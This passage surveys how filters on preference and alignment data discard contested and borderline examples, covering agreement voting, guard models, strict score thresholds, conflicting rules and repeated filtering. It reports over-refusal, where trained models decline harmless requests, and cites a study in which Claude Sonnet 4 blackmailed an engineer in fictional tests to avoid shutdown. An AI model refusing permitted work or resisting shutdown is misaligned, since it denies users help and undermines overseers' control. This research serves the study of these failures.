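*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) compared filter judges' decisions with people's views of the same examples. Its dataset is meant for testing judges rather than training models, but developers could build preference data in the same way. A customer-service agent performs a task twice, with instructions to do well, acceptably or badly on one of three criteria (friendliness, clear communication or resolving the customer's problem). The attempt in which the agent was told to do better is labeled "better". Two small language models then compare the attempts without seeing the instructions, and the pair is kept only if both choose the one labeled better. Otherwise, the agent tries again, up to two more times.

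This process produced 1,000 pairs from 1,125 combinations of task and criterion. To check the filter, six people in two panels of three judged 150 pairs from the first round of attempts, including those that the filter had removed. The label matched the majority of the panel for 73.3% of all the pairs and 84.6% of those that passed. The published percentages and counts give the following breakdown:

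| | Label matched the majority | Label did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 88 | 16 | 104 |
| Removed | 22 | 24 | 46 |

The filter removed 60% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, but also 20% of those whose labels people accepted. The second judge contributed little. It removed ten pairs that the first had passed, and people agreed with the label on eight of them.

The filter removed 10 of the 31 pairs whose labels people accepted for clear communication, compared with 6 of 34 for resolving the problem and 6 of 45 for friendliness. These counts are small, but they suggest that a filter can discard more sound examples where quality is harder to judge. Retries restored most of the balance between criteria, and clear communication made up 32% of the final dataset. But retries could not restore the kinds of pair that the judges had rejected, because every replacement had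 to satisfy the same two judges.

The panel members also rated their confidence in each choice, from 0 for a guess to 2 for certain. If the filter mainly removed pairs that people found difficult, average confidence should have risen. It went from 1.49 to 1.51. The first judge's kept and removed pairs had the same average. The second judge's removed pairs averaged 1.30, but there were only ten of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chang and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about 0.20, so they may have missed a smaller one.

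They conclude that the judges discarded pairs on which people split, rather than pairs that people found difficult. The confidence ratings support the claim that the discarded pairs were not the difficult ones, but the evidence that people split on them is weak. Removing pairs that divided people should have made agreement among the panel members much higher, but it rose only from 0.350 to 0.383 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

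A simpler explanation is that the filter mostly removed pairs with wrong labels. An agent told to do badly sometimes does well anyway, which makes the label wrong. For 22 of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected, most of the panel also preferred the attempt labeled worse. The filter seems to have removed many of these mislabeled pairs while leaving much of the human disagreement in place. The three-judge example relied on the assumption that judges would be uncertain about the same examples that divide people, and the results of Zhang and colleagues are a reason to doubt it.

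### The case for agreement filtering

The strongest evidence for agreement filters comes from preference data with many wrong labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained a series of reward models on 26 million of them. In the large-scale stage, they compared each pair's original label with the predictions of two reward models: the best model from an earlier stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-verified labels. The filter kept pairs whose labels matched the models' predictions. In an experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added those pairs to the training data.

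They then asked people to judge samples of the kept and reversed pairs:

| Models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the earlier stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The final filter was much more accurate than the older ones, but most of the improvement came from the human-verified labels behind the gold model, and only a small part came from agreement. Adding the best model to the gold model raised the two figures by two and four points. Combining the older models, which came from the same series, gave no improvement over the better one alone, as one would expect if they share mistakes. The paper does not give the sample sizes, so the smaller differences may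 be noise.

Training results follow the same pattern. After eight rounds of an earlier stage, reward models trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering with a language model and the best reward model, without human guidance, raised this to 74.2. Filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0, and reversing the rejected labels as well raised it to 83.0. But scores on these benchmarks mostly depend on choosing the one response marked as better, so losing ambiguous examples would hardly affect them.

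Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. In the most successful, six public reward models scored both responses, and the team deleted a pair if more than half of them preferred the response marked as worse. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the remaining pairs with DPO and measured its responses with a separate reward model:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Deleted if most objected | Deleted if all six objected |
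|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 6.28 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.21 |

The majority rule had the highest average reward of any method on all four datasets. The rule in the last column deletes only the pairs that all six models flag, which are a subset of those the majority rule deletes. One would expect its scores to fall between those of the other two columns, but on three datasets they are lower than both. Large variation between training runs may explain this, in which case some of the majority rule's advantage could also be chance. But the majority rule also beat no cleaning in most tests with other models and training methods, so its benefit is likely real.

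Yeh and Li suggest that voting works well partly because pairs of similar quality get mixed votes and are therefore more likely to be removed. The arithmetic doesn't support this if each model votes independently and has a 50% chance of objecting to such a pair. At least four of the six models must object to remove it, which happens 34% of the time, whereas a single judge would remove it 50% of the time. The unanimity rule with three judges would remove 75% of these pairs. The majority rule may have worked well because it mostly deletes pairs whose labels are probably wrong and keeps many of the contested ones.

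The filter still removes some ambiguous prompts. The researchers examined 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. They regard deleting these pairs as an advantage, because the responses tended to be generic or made up. But users send vague requests, and a model has to learn to respond to them. If neither response asks for the missing information, writing a better one would be more useful than deleting the pair. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how many reliable pairs a filter wrongly deletes.

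Yeh and Li also differ from Liu and colleagues on whether to reverse suspicious labels. Reversing usually did worse than deleting in Yeh and Li's tests, but it helped in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The accuracy of the filters may explain the difference. People agreed with 92% of the reversals by the best and gold models but only 60% of those by the two older models. At 60%, reversing labels adds two wrong labels for every three it corrects, while deleting the pairs adds none.

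### When the majority is wrong

Some evidence also supports voting among a model's own answers. Over four rounds of training, Lin and colleagues' judge improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of image-related responses. But the team used voting only to label questions with short answers. For open-ended questions, they created worse responses by inserting errors, so the overall gain doesn't show how well voting works by itself.

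An agreement filter depends on the right answer being the most common one. On hard questions it may not be, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly, as *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found for some math problems. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. It answers eight times, and the filter requires five identical answers. The common mistake reaches five votes 36% of the time, and the right answer 6% of the time. About 86% of the labels that pass are therefore wrong, compared with 70% of the model's individual answers.

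In this case the filter makes the labels worse, and taking more samples would only make the wrong answer more certain to win the vote. Building preference pairs from the votes can do further damage. If the rejected response is chosen at random from the model's other responses, it will be the correct answer about 60% of the time, and training would then teach the judge to prefer the common mistake.

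A stricter threshold can't solve this problem, because agreement measures only how consistent the model is. A developer needs an outside check, such as a sample of questions with known answers. The check should report accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, since a high average can hide a group of hard questions on which the majority answer is usually wrong.

### Alternatives to deleting split votes

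Instead of deleting a contested example, a developer can train on the division of opinion. A soft label replaces a yes or no with the share of votes for each side. If a share $q$ of judges prefers response A, and the model predicts that preference with probability $p$, the loss is

$$L = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability $p$ equals the target $q$. Most reward models calculate $p$ from the difference between the two responses' scores, so the ideal difference is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 0.41 for a 60% preference and 2.94 for a 95% preference. With an ordinary label, $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the scores apart even if the vote was close.

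Soft labels alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on every annotator's vote separately, which has much the same effect as using soft labels. These models made less extreme predictions but were no better at identifying contested pairs. One reason is that a single difference in score is zero both when everyone finds two responses equally good and when people feel strongly about them in opposite directions, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

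Their solution was to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between responses A and B then has mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two rewards. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a significant preference. Suppose the mean difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If its standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will, and that 45% will have a significant preference, divided equally between the two responses.

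This method raised the AUROC for identifying diverging pairs from 0.46 to 0.62 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without reducing the model's accuracy at predicting preferences. A related model that predicted the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are still too low for reliable decisions about individual examples. At 0.62, the model ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a diverging one 38% of the time.

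A developer who has already paid for several judges can keep the raw votes at almost no extra cost. Later users can then choose a different threshold or create soft labels without running the judges again. But three votes give only a rough estimate of how the judges split. If the true split is 60 to 40, the observed share has a standard error of 28 percentage points, and it takes 24 independent votes to reduce this to 10 points. Adding votes from correlated judges improves the estimate much less, and even a precise estimate would describe disagreement among the judges rather than among people.

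The pipeline can also abstain on contested examples and send them to people. The easiest way is to let judges declare a tie, but the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared ties about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed as on pairs where they disagreed. Abstaining whenever several judges split is more promising if the judges are reasonably independent. In the three-judge example, where a fifth of the pool was contested, this would send 26% of the examples to people, and 56% of those would be contested. People could then correct the errors, clarify the vague prompts and record the disagreements that remain.

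## Safety filters and borderline cases in alignment data

Agreement filters remove contested examples because judges disagree about them. A single safety classifier can remove many of the same examples because it is least certain about requests near the limit of what a model should do. This loss matters most in alignment data, which teaches a model when to refuse and how to handle conflicts between principles.

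Developers filter alignment data mainly with guard models and compliance judges. A guard model, also called a guardrail model, estimates whether a prompt or response is unsafe, and the pipeline drops whatever it flags. A compliance judge scores how well a response follows a set of written rules. If either one removes most of the borderline cases, the model trains mostly on requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This can cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones.

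### Why edge cases miss the cutoff

Suppose a guard model gives each example a probability $u$ of being unsafe. Keeping an unsafe example costs the developer $C_U$, and discarding a safe one costs $C_S$. Discarding is the cheaper choice on average when $u\,C_U > (1-u)\,C_S$, which rearranges to

$$u > \frac{C_S}{C_S+C_U}$$

Suppose a guard model estimates the probability $u$ that an example is unsafe. If keeping an unsafe example does nine times as much damage as discarding a safe one, the best cutoff is $u=0.1$. The filter then discards examples with $u=0.15$, although 85% of them are safe if the guard model's probabilities are accurate.

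A safety filter that discards every example above a cutoff also discards the safe ones. Discarding any one of these is sensible, since losing a single safe example hardly matters when a hundred similar ones remain. But together they may be the only examples that show how to help with an alarming request.

A parent might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that they can store them apart. A good answer names bleach with ammonia and bleach with acidic cleaners, and explains what to do after an accident, but leaves out quantities, which the parent doesn't need. A guard model may give the prompt a $u$ of 0.3 because it contains the words "poisonous gas", in which case the filter removes it from the harmless prompts. Some pipelines might then add it to the harmful prompts, where the expected response is a refusal.

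Suppose the prompt survives, and the generator writes 70 helpful answers and 30 refusals. A judge scores each response on three criteria, and the filter keeps only those with full marks on all three. Refusals are simple to score, so each has a 90% chance of full marks on each criterion. Helpful answers mix information with warnings and have a 60% chance. If the scores are independent, about 22 refusals and 15 helpful answers survive, and the share of refusals rises from 30% to 59%. If the three scores always agreed, the share would be 39%. In both cases, refusals to this parent make up a larger share of the responses after filtering than before.

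The scoring rule can matter as much as the judge. This table applies three rules to the same made-up scores out of 10:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of 8 or more | Safety score of 10 | At least 7 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 10 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Names the products, leaves out quantities | 7 | 9 | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Includes quantities | 10 | 6 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |

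Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores lets a very helpful response pass despite poor safety, while requiring a perfect safety score keeps only the refusal. Setting a separate minimum for each score works here, but only because the safety minimum is below a perfect score, which leaves some room for judgment.

### Keeping only full scores

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a very strict threshold in *STAR-1*. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, and the team wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then received each request with the policy for its category and wrote its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on safety, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and the soundness of the reasoning.

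Only 2,368 examples, or 5.8%, got 10 out of 10 on all three. The team cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example from the combinations of source and category that had the most. This protects the balance of subjects but not the mix of difficulty, so the final dataset could have a reasonable number of privacy requests but include only the clearest ones.

High-scoring examples made better training data by the team's main measure. Models trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples gave safe responses 11.9 percentage points more often than models trained on 1,000 medium-scoring ones, averaged over two model sizes. Because the datasets were the same size, this is a fairly good test of the filter. But the safety benchmarks measure how often a model responds safely to harmful or adversarial requests, so a model that refused everything would score extremely well.

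Wang and colleagues found that the trained models refused too much. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests resembling dangerous ones, the two models they tested avoided over-refusal only 68.9% of the time. To reduce this, they had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the 1,000 harmful requests and DeepSeek-R1 answer them, then filtered the results down to 915 examples. Adding these examples raised the figure to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

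The original over-refusal is better explained by the source data than by the strict filter. Every request in that data was harmful, so the model had no examples of a harmless request that it should reason about and then answer. A random sample from the same pool would also have lacked such examples.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of four sizes with several methods and measured over-refusal on the harmless XSTest prompts. One method, DirectRefusal, trains on immediate refusals of harmful requests. Two others, SafeChain and ThinkSafe, include harmless requests in their training data.

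| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 83.6% | 61.6% | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| STAR-1 | 22.4% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| SafeChain | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 6.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The choice of prompts seems to affect over-refusal more than the strictness of the filter does, although the methods differ in many other ways. The two methods that include harmless requests, SafeChain and ThinkSafe, have the lowest over-refusal, even though both also filter their responses for safety. SafeChain is weak evidence because the 8B model trained on it became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a model that rarely refuses any request will also rarely refuse harmless ones. ThinkSafe is better evidence because it cut the 8B model's harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of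 harmful requests, from 35.1% to 9.1% with almost no increase in over-refusal.

### When every response must pass

A filter can also remove whole prompts. SafeChain samples five responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a guard model accepts all five. If each response passes independently with probability $\alpha$, the prompt survives with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77% when $\alpha = 0.95$, 33% when $\alpha = 0.8$, and 3% when $\alpha = 0.5$. If one accepted response were enough, a prompt with $\alpha = 0.5$ would survive 97% of the time.

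The all-five rule is reasonable if the guard model makes mistakes, since five acceptances are better evidence than one. But the rule removes most of the prompts to which the model being trained responds inconsistently, and it has the most to learn from those. Lee and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen3-8B's own responses and trained the model on what remained. Its average score across three harmfulness tests and XSTest rose from 19.6 to 21.3 (lower is better), so it apparently learned nothing useful about safety.

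ThinkSafe brought the same average down to 4.5. Before each harmful prompt, it adds an instruction that labels the prompt harmful and directs the model to refuse. A guard model checks the response, and the team removes the instruction before training. This gives many more acceptable responses to difficult prompts. The comparison changes both the instruction and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much harm the all-five rule did by itself. If a borderline prompt such as the cleaning-products question is wrongly labeled harmful, the method will produce a refusal, and the guard model will probably accept it.

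Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a guard model can change the responses to a harmless prompt. Let $s$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether the response is correct. The difference between its average over the accepted responses and its average over all responses is at most the rejection rate:

$$\left|E_{\text{kept}}[s]-E[s]\right| \le 1-\alpha$$

If the guard model rejects 1% of the responses to a recipe request, filtering can change their average correctness by at most one percentage point. In the cleaning-products example, the filter rejected 63% of the responses, so the limit is 63 points, and the share of refusals rose by 29 points. A low average rejection rate over all harmless prompts therefore suggests that filtering has little effect on ordinary requests, but the effect on the few that sound dangerous may still be large.

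### Pairs that fail because of their labels

A high rejection rate can also have a much simpler cause, which is that many pairs don't fit the pattern the researchers need. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, combined 92,840 preference pairs from two widely used datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini classify every response, kept the pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe, and dropped the rest.

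Most pairs failed the filter, which required the preferred response to be safe and the rejected one to be unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only that a response was the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being less helpful. These two figures alone mean that at most 15% of the pairs could pass. The paper describes another dataset of 45,175 pairs as roughly four times as large as its final one, so the final one has around 11,000 pairs, or 12% of the original pairs.

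The original datasets were labeled for a different question, and training on those labels as safety labels would have taught a model to prefer many unsafe responses, so the 88% figure should not be read as the share of hard cases lost. However, the rule also removes every pair in which both responses are safe. This excludes pairs that rank a careful answer about cleaning products above a needless refusal, which a model needs to learn not to over-refuse.

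The missing pairs did no visible harm in this case. Kumar and colleagues started with models whose built-in safety training had been removed, so the models complied with most harmful requests. After DPO on the filtered pairs, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% with ordinary training and 9.9% with the researchers' own method, which introduces harder pairs gradually. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero with both methods.

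This is the best evidence here that a strict safety filter doesn't have to produce over-refusal, but it has two limits. The starting models rarely refused, so there was less over-refusal to correct. And the harmless prompts in XSTest are ones a model should answer in full, so they don't test whether a model can give partial help.

The same study suggests that having few training examples of a type of harm can make models less safe on clearly harmful requests. Categories of harm that each accounted for less than 5% of the training prompts made up 39% of the test prompts. With ordinary training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in these rare categories, compared with 16.5% in the better-represented categories. Some of the rare categories may be harder, but a filter that left only a few examples of a category could plausibly have a similar effect.

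### A filter that removes everything a model might refuse

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, improved benchmark results with a filter that had no safety rule but removed nearly all the unsafe prompts. They started with 20,000 prompts that people had written to a chatbot, and had Llama 3.1 8B generate 64 responses to each. For each prompt, they formed a preference pair from the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The filter kept a prompt only if its lowest-scoring response was above the median for such responses in both reward and length, and the reward gap between the pair was below the median.

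The filter is based on the idea that unclear prompts lead to poor or widely varying responses. It kept 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts. The model trained on these had a length-controlled win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.4% for the model trained on the full set, and it also did better on two other tests of general helpfulness. The smaller amount of data does not explain the improvement, because the win rate was 45.5% when a language model judged the prompts directly and kept a similar number.

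To see what the filter had removed, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a large Llama model answer each prompt three times each, and called a prompt unsafe if any of the six responses was a refusal for safety reasons. By this definition, 12.27% of the original prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.00% of those that passed the filter. The definition covers many borderline prompts. A prompt that the models decline 20% of the time has a 74% chance of being called unsafe.

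The filter is so thorough because it depends on the worst of 64 responses to each prompt. Refusals tend to be short and get low rewards, so a single refusal is likely to be the worst response and cause the prompt to be removed. If a model refuses a prompt 5% of the time, at least one of 64 responses will be a refusal 96% of the time. The filter can therefore remove a prompt that the model almost always answers. Filtering on the length of the worst response alone reduced the share of unsafe prompts to 0.02%, while filtering on the reward gap alone left it at 8.07%.

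The results are good evidence that the filter helps with ordinary requests, but they don't show that it is safe to use on alignment data, because Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluation to future work. The filtered set contains almost no pairs in which one response refuses and the other helps, so a model can't learn from it which of the two is right. A model that already behaves well may continue to do so, but this dataset won't correct one that refuses too much or too little. Removing ambiguous prompts also raises a wider dispute about whether difficult preference pairs help or harm training, but the more immediate concern for edge cases is that refusals have disappeared from the data.

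### Improving the response instead of dropping the example

Fang and colleagues, who mixed generated safety data into later fine-tuning, tested an alternative to dropping the answers that their guardrail model flagged. The table shows the average share of harmful responses after fine-tuning, for different treatments of the flagged answers:

| Safety data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
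| Flagged answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Flagged answers removed | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Flagged answers rewritten | 0.58% | 0.50% |

For Llama 3, removing the flagged answers was only a little better than using no safety data, while rewriting them nearly eliminated harmful responses. OLMo 2 was already much safer, and how the flagged answers were handled made little difference. This makes sense if a model learns little from questions it already answers safely. A model with few failures also has few examples worth rewriting.

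When there were enough flagged answers, the team drew half of the safety examples from them, a much larger share than flagged answers made up in the generated data. The gain for Llama 3 may therefore come partly from giving these examples more weight, and not only from rewriting. An experiment that kept flagged answers at their original share would measure the effect of rewriting alone.

The harmful score also improves whenever a model refuses, whether or not refusal is the best response. Fang and colleagues treat Llama 3's agreement to write the crime-novel murder scene as a failure, and describe rewriting as a way to teach the model to refuse such requests. A model trained this way could get a better harmful score while becoming less useful to novelists. The result supports keeping difficult prompts in the data, but someone still has to decide whether the guardrail classified them correctly.

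In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain from better responses at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests. They then generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, but training on about 10,000 transcripts that had passed a judge's check for good behavior reduced the rate only to 15%.

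Filtering with a preference model (also called a reward model) worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model judged appropriate behavior poorly in these situations. This is a particular risk for edge cases, because a model that misjudges them will make the same mistakes when used as a filter.

Changing how the model wrote the responses worked much better. The team added instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for human decisions while generating the data, then removed them before training. The responses then contained more explicit ethical reasoning. With the same kind of filter, the misbehavior rate after training fell to about 3%, or about 1% when the team increased the data to roughly 85 million tokens. Both datasets contained only good behavior, so a filter that checked the final action couldn't distinguish a response that ignored the chance to misbehave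 from one that explained why misbehaving would be wrong.

A much smaller dataset of about 3 million tokens worked just as well. In its conversations, a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behavior, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

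This experiment shows that ethically ambiguous requests can be very efficient training data, and a filter that favors clear-cut cases would probably discard many of them. The evidence about filters is indirect, because the experiment compares ways of choosing data. The benefit also depended on Claude rewriting each response after checking it against the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Skipping the revision of the prompts gave a rate of 2%. Edge cases seem to be valuable when the responses to them are good, so a developer who only loosens the filter may gain very little.

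### When two rules apply

Conflicting rules create another problem for compliance judges. Suppose a user says a friend is threatening suicide and asks how to find the friend's address. A rule about self-harm favors getting help to the friend quickly, and a rule about privacy forbids helping people locate someone. A good response might explain how to contact emergency services, who can find the address, and how to keep the friend talking.

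A filter that checks each rule separately and requires full compliance with both could fail this response on both. A judge may call it unhelpful in an emergency because it doesn't provide the address, and may also fault it for helping to locate someone. When two rules truly conflict, every response breaks at least one of them, so the filter rejects them all, no matter how good the generator is or how many responses are sampled.

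The scoring in STAR-1 creates a related risk. GPT-4o could assign a request to more than one category, and the judge then checked that the response applied only the relevant rules from the assigned policy. If GPT-4o had filed the address question only under privacy, a response that also discussed the danger to the friend could have lost points for bringing in another policy, and the requirement for full marks would then have removed it. The check is meant to stop a model from reciting irrelevant rules, which is a legitimate purpose, but it depends on the category being right before anyone has thought through the case.

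A judge that is given the full set of rules and their priorities could accept a response that sets one rule aside for a good reason, but it also has more grounds to excuse a real violation. A developer who switches from single rules to a full set should therefore test the judge on both clear violations and conflicts between rules, because a higher acceptance rate alone could mean either better judgment or lower standards.

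### Does filtering cause failures on edge cases?

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) define an edge case by three signs: conflict between objectives, disagreement among people with a legitimate stake, or missing information that makes a responsible answer impossible. They argue that dataset builders treat disagreement as noise and filter out examples on which annotators disagree, so the model learns to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. Evaluation hides the problem, because a benchmark that scores single responses may penalize a model for asking a necessary question.

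To illustrate this, they wrote 91 prompts and collected responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the edge case properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. For instance, a response could look suitably cautious but fail because the model hadn't asked whether the user had authorization. The researchers present the pilot as a demonstration and make no claims about differences between the models.

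Some filters remove examples with low annotator agreement, as in *HelpSteer2*, but it is less clear that these examples mostly contain conflicts of values. In *Diverging Preferences*, length was the most common cause of disagreement, and safety was a much rarer one. *PADMÉ* also found that a filter based on two judges left much of the human disagreement in place. Agreement filters can remove value conflicts, but they also remove a lot of disagreement about style.

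The last step in the argument, that filtering the data causes these failures, has the least support. The pilot measures how models behave but doesn't compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. A model could fail to ask about authorization because its training data lacked such cases, because the data paired them with poor responses, or because its training rewarded quick answers. The results from Anthropic make poor responses in the data a serious possibility. Because all 91 prompts are edge cases, the pilot also can't detect whether a model asks unnecessary questions about ordinary requests.

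None of the experiments discussed here isolates the effect of filtering on over-refusal. Wang and colleagues varied the score threshold but measured only its effects on safety and reasoning. Their over-refusal test changed the prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured over-refusal, but they trained all their models on filtered pairs. To separate the effect of the filter from that of the prompts, a developer could start with one pool of harmful, harmless and borderline requests, then train one model on the filtered examples and another on a random sample of the same size. A third model could be trained on filtered examples with the original mix of requests restored. If the first model over-refused and the third didn't, the filter's change to the mix would be the likely cause.

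Such a test would need a large set of borderline prompts. The XSTest scores that Lee and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 harmless prompts. With 250 prompts, the difference between over-refusal rates of 7% and 11% has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the test could easily miss it. The set should also include prompts that call for partial help, and the scoring should count both refusals and unrestricted answers to these as failures.

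## What happens when filtering is repeated

Many developers filter more than once. After training on the examples that passed, the model generates another batch, which goes through the same filter. Each batch reflects what passed in the previous round, so if the filter accepts hard examples moderately less often than easy ones, most of the hard examples can disappear within a few rounds.

### The odds of a hard example

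Suppose a filter accepts hard examples half as often as easy ones, and each newly trained model generates the two kinds in exactly the proportions of its training data. Let $h_t$ be the share of hard examples after $t$ rounds, and let $a_H$ and $a_E$ be the acceptance rates for hard and easy examples. Filtering multiplies the number of hard examples by $a_H$ and the number of easy ones by $a_E$, so

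$$\frac{h_{t+1}}{1-h_{t+1}}=\frac{a_H}{a_E}\cdot\frac{h_t}{1-h_t}$$

The odds that an example is hard therefore halve each round. A starting share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After three rounds the odds are about 0.031, and the share has fallen from 20% to 11%, then 6%, then 3%.

The overall acceptance rate can rise even as hard examples become rarer. If the filter accepts 80% of easy examples and 40% of hard ones, the rate rises from 72% for the first batch to 79% for the fourth, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the model. The dataset also doesn't have to shrink, because the developer can keep generating examples until it reaches the planned size.

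This calculation assumes that the model writes its own prompts. With a fixed list of problems, such as the one Ding and colleagues used to study tail narrowing, the model attempts every hard problem again each round. The calculation also ignores generalization. If training on easy problems helps the model solve hard ones, the two acceptance rates move closer together. If the ratio between them is 0.5 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.9 in the third, the hard share falls to about 8% instead of 3%.

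The strength of the filter can change between rounds. A fixed threshold stops selecting once everything the model generates passes it, but a rule that keeps the top 10% of each batch removes 90% of every batch, however many rounds are run. Many developers also add new human data between rounds, which can replace some of what the filter removed.

### Repeated filtering as optimization

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive a more general version of this result. In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the output's reward. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. When $K$ is very large, the probability of each output changes as follows:

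$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E[e^{r}]}$$

This is the formula for the data kept after one filter, with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the acceptance rate. Accepting hard examples half as often is the same as lowering their reward by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

After $t$ rounds, filtering has multiplied the original probabilities $p_0(x)$ by a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises a model's reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point, has an ideal solution proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the two match when $\beta=1/t$. Repeating a filter ten times therefore optimizes for its score with a tenth of the penalty that one round implies. If the score slightly favors long or confident answers, repeated filtering also strengthens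 that preference.

Comparing fewer outputs at a time weakens the effect. If the user chooses between two outputs and the reward gap is still 0.69, a hard share of 20% falls to about 7% after three rounds. But for any $K$ above one, all the probability eventually moves to the outputs with the highest reward. The proof assumes that the reward never changes and that each model reproduces its training distribution exactly.

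Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated filtering on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their image generator produced 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500 based on a reward. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary quality filtering. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, so the rule favored no particular class. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. A judge or perplexity threshold could similarly make the mix of subjects in a text dataset more uneven.

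### Early gains, then the verifier's mistakes

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can narrow what it produces, even without an explicit filter. Researchers call this model collapse. They don't agree on an exact definition, but the term usually means a loss of quality or diversity. One cause is that a finite sample will miss some rare examples by chance, so the next model can't learn to produce them.

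An early experiment shows why correctness is a poor measure of this loss. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a very small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions, then trained each new model from scratch on the previous one's outputs. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation all of them were. By the 39th, the model produced only one expression. The researchers didn't filter the outputs, but they used a sampling setting that makes likely tokens even likelier, which favors typical expressions much as a mild filter would.

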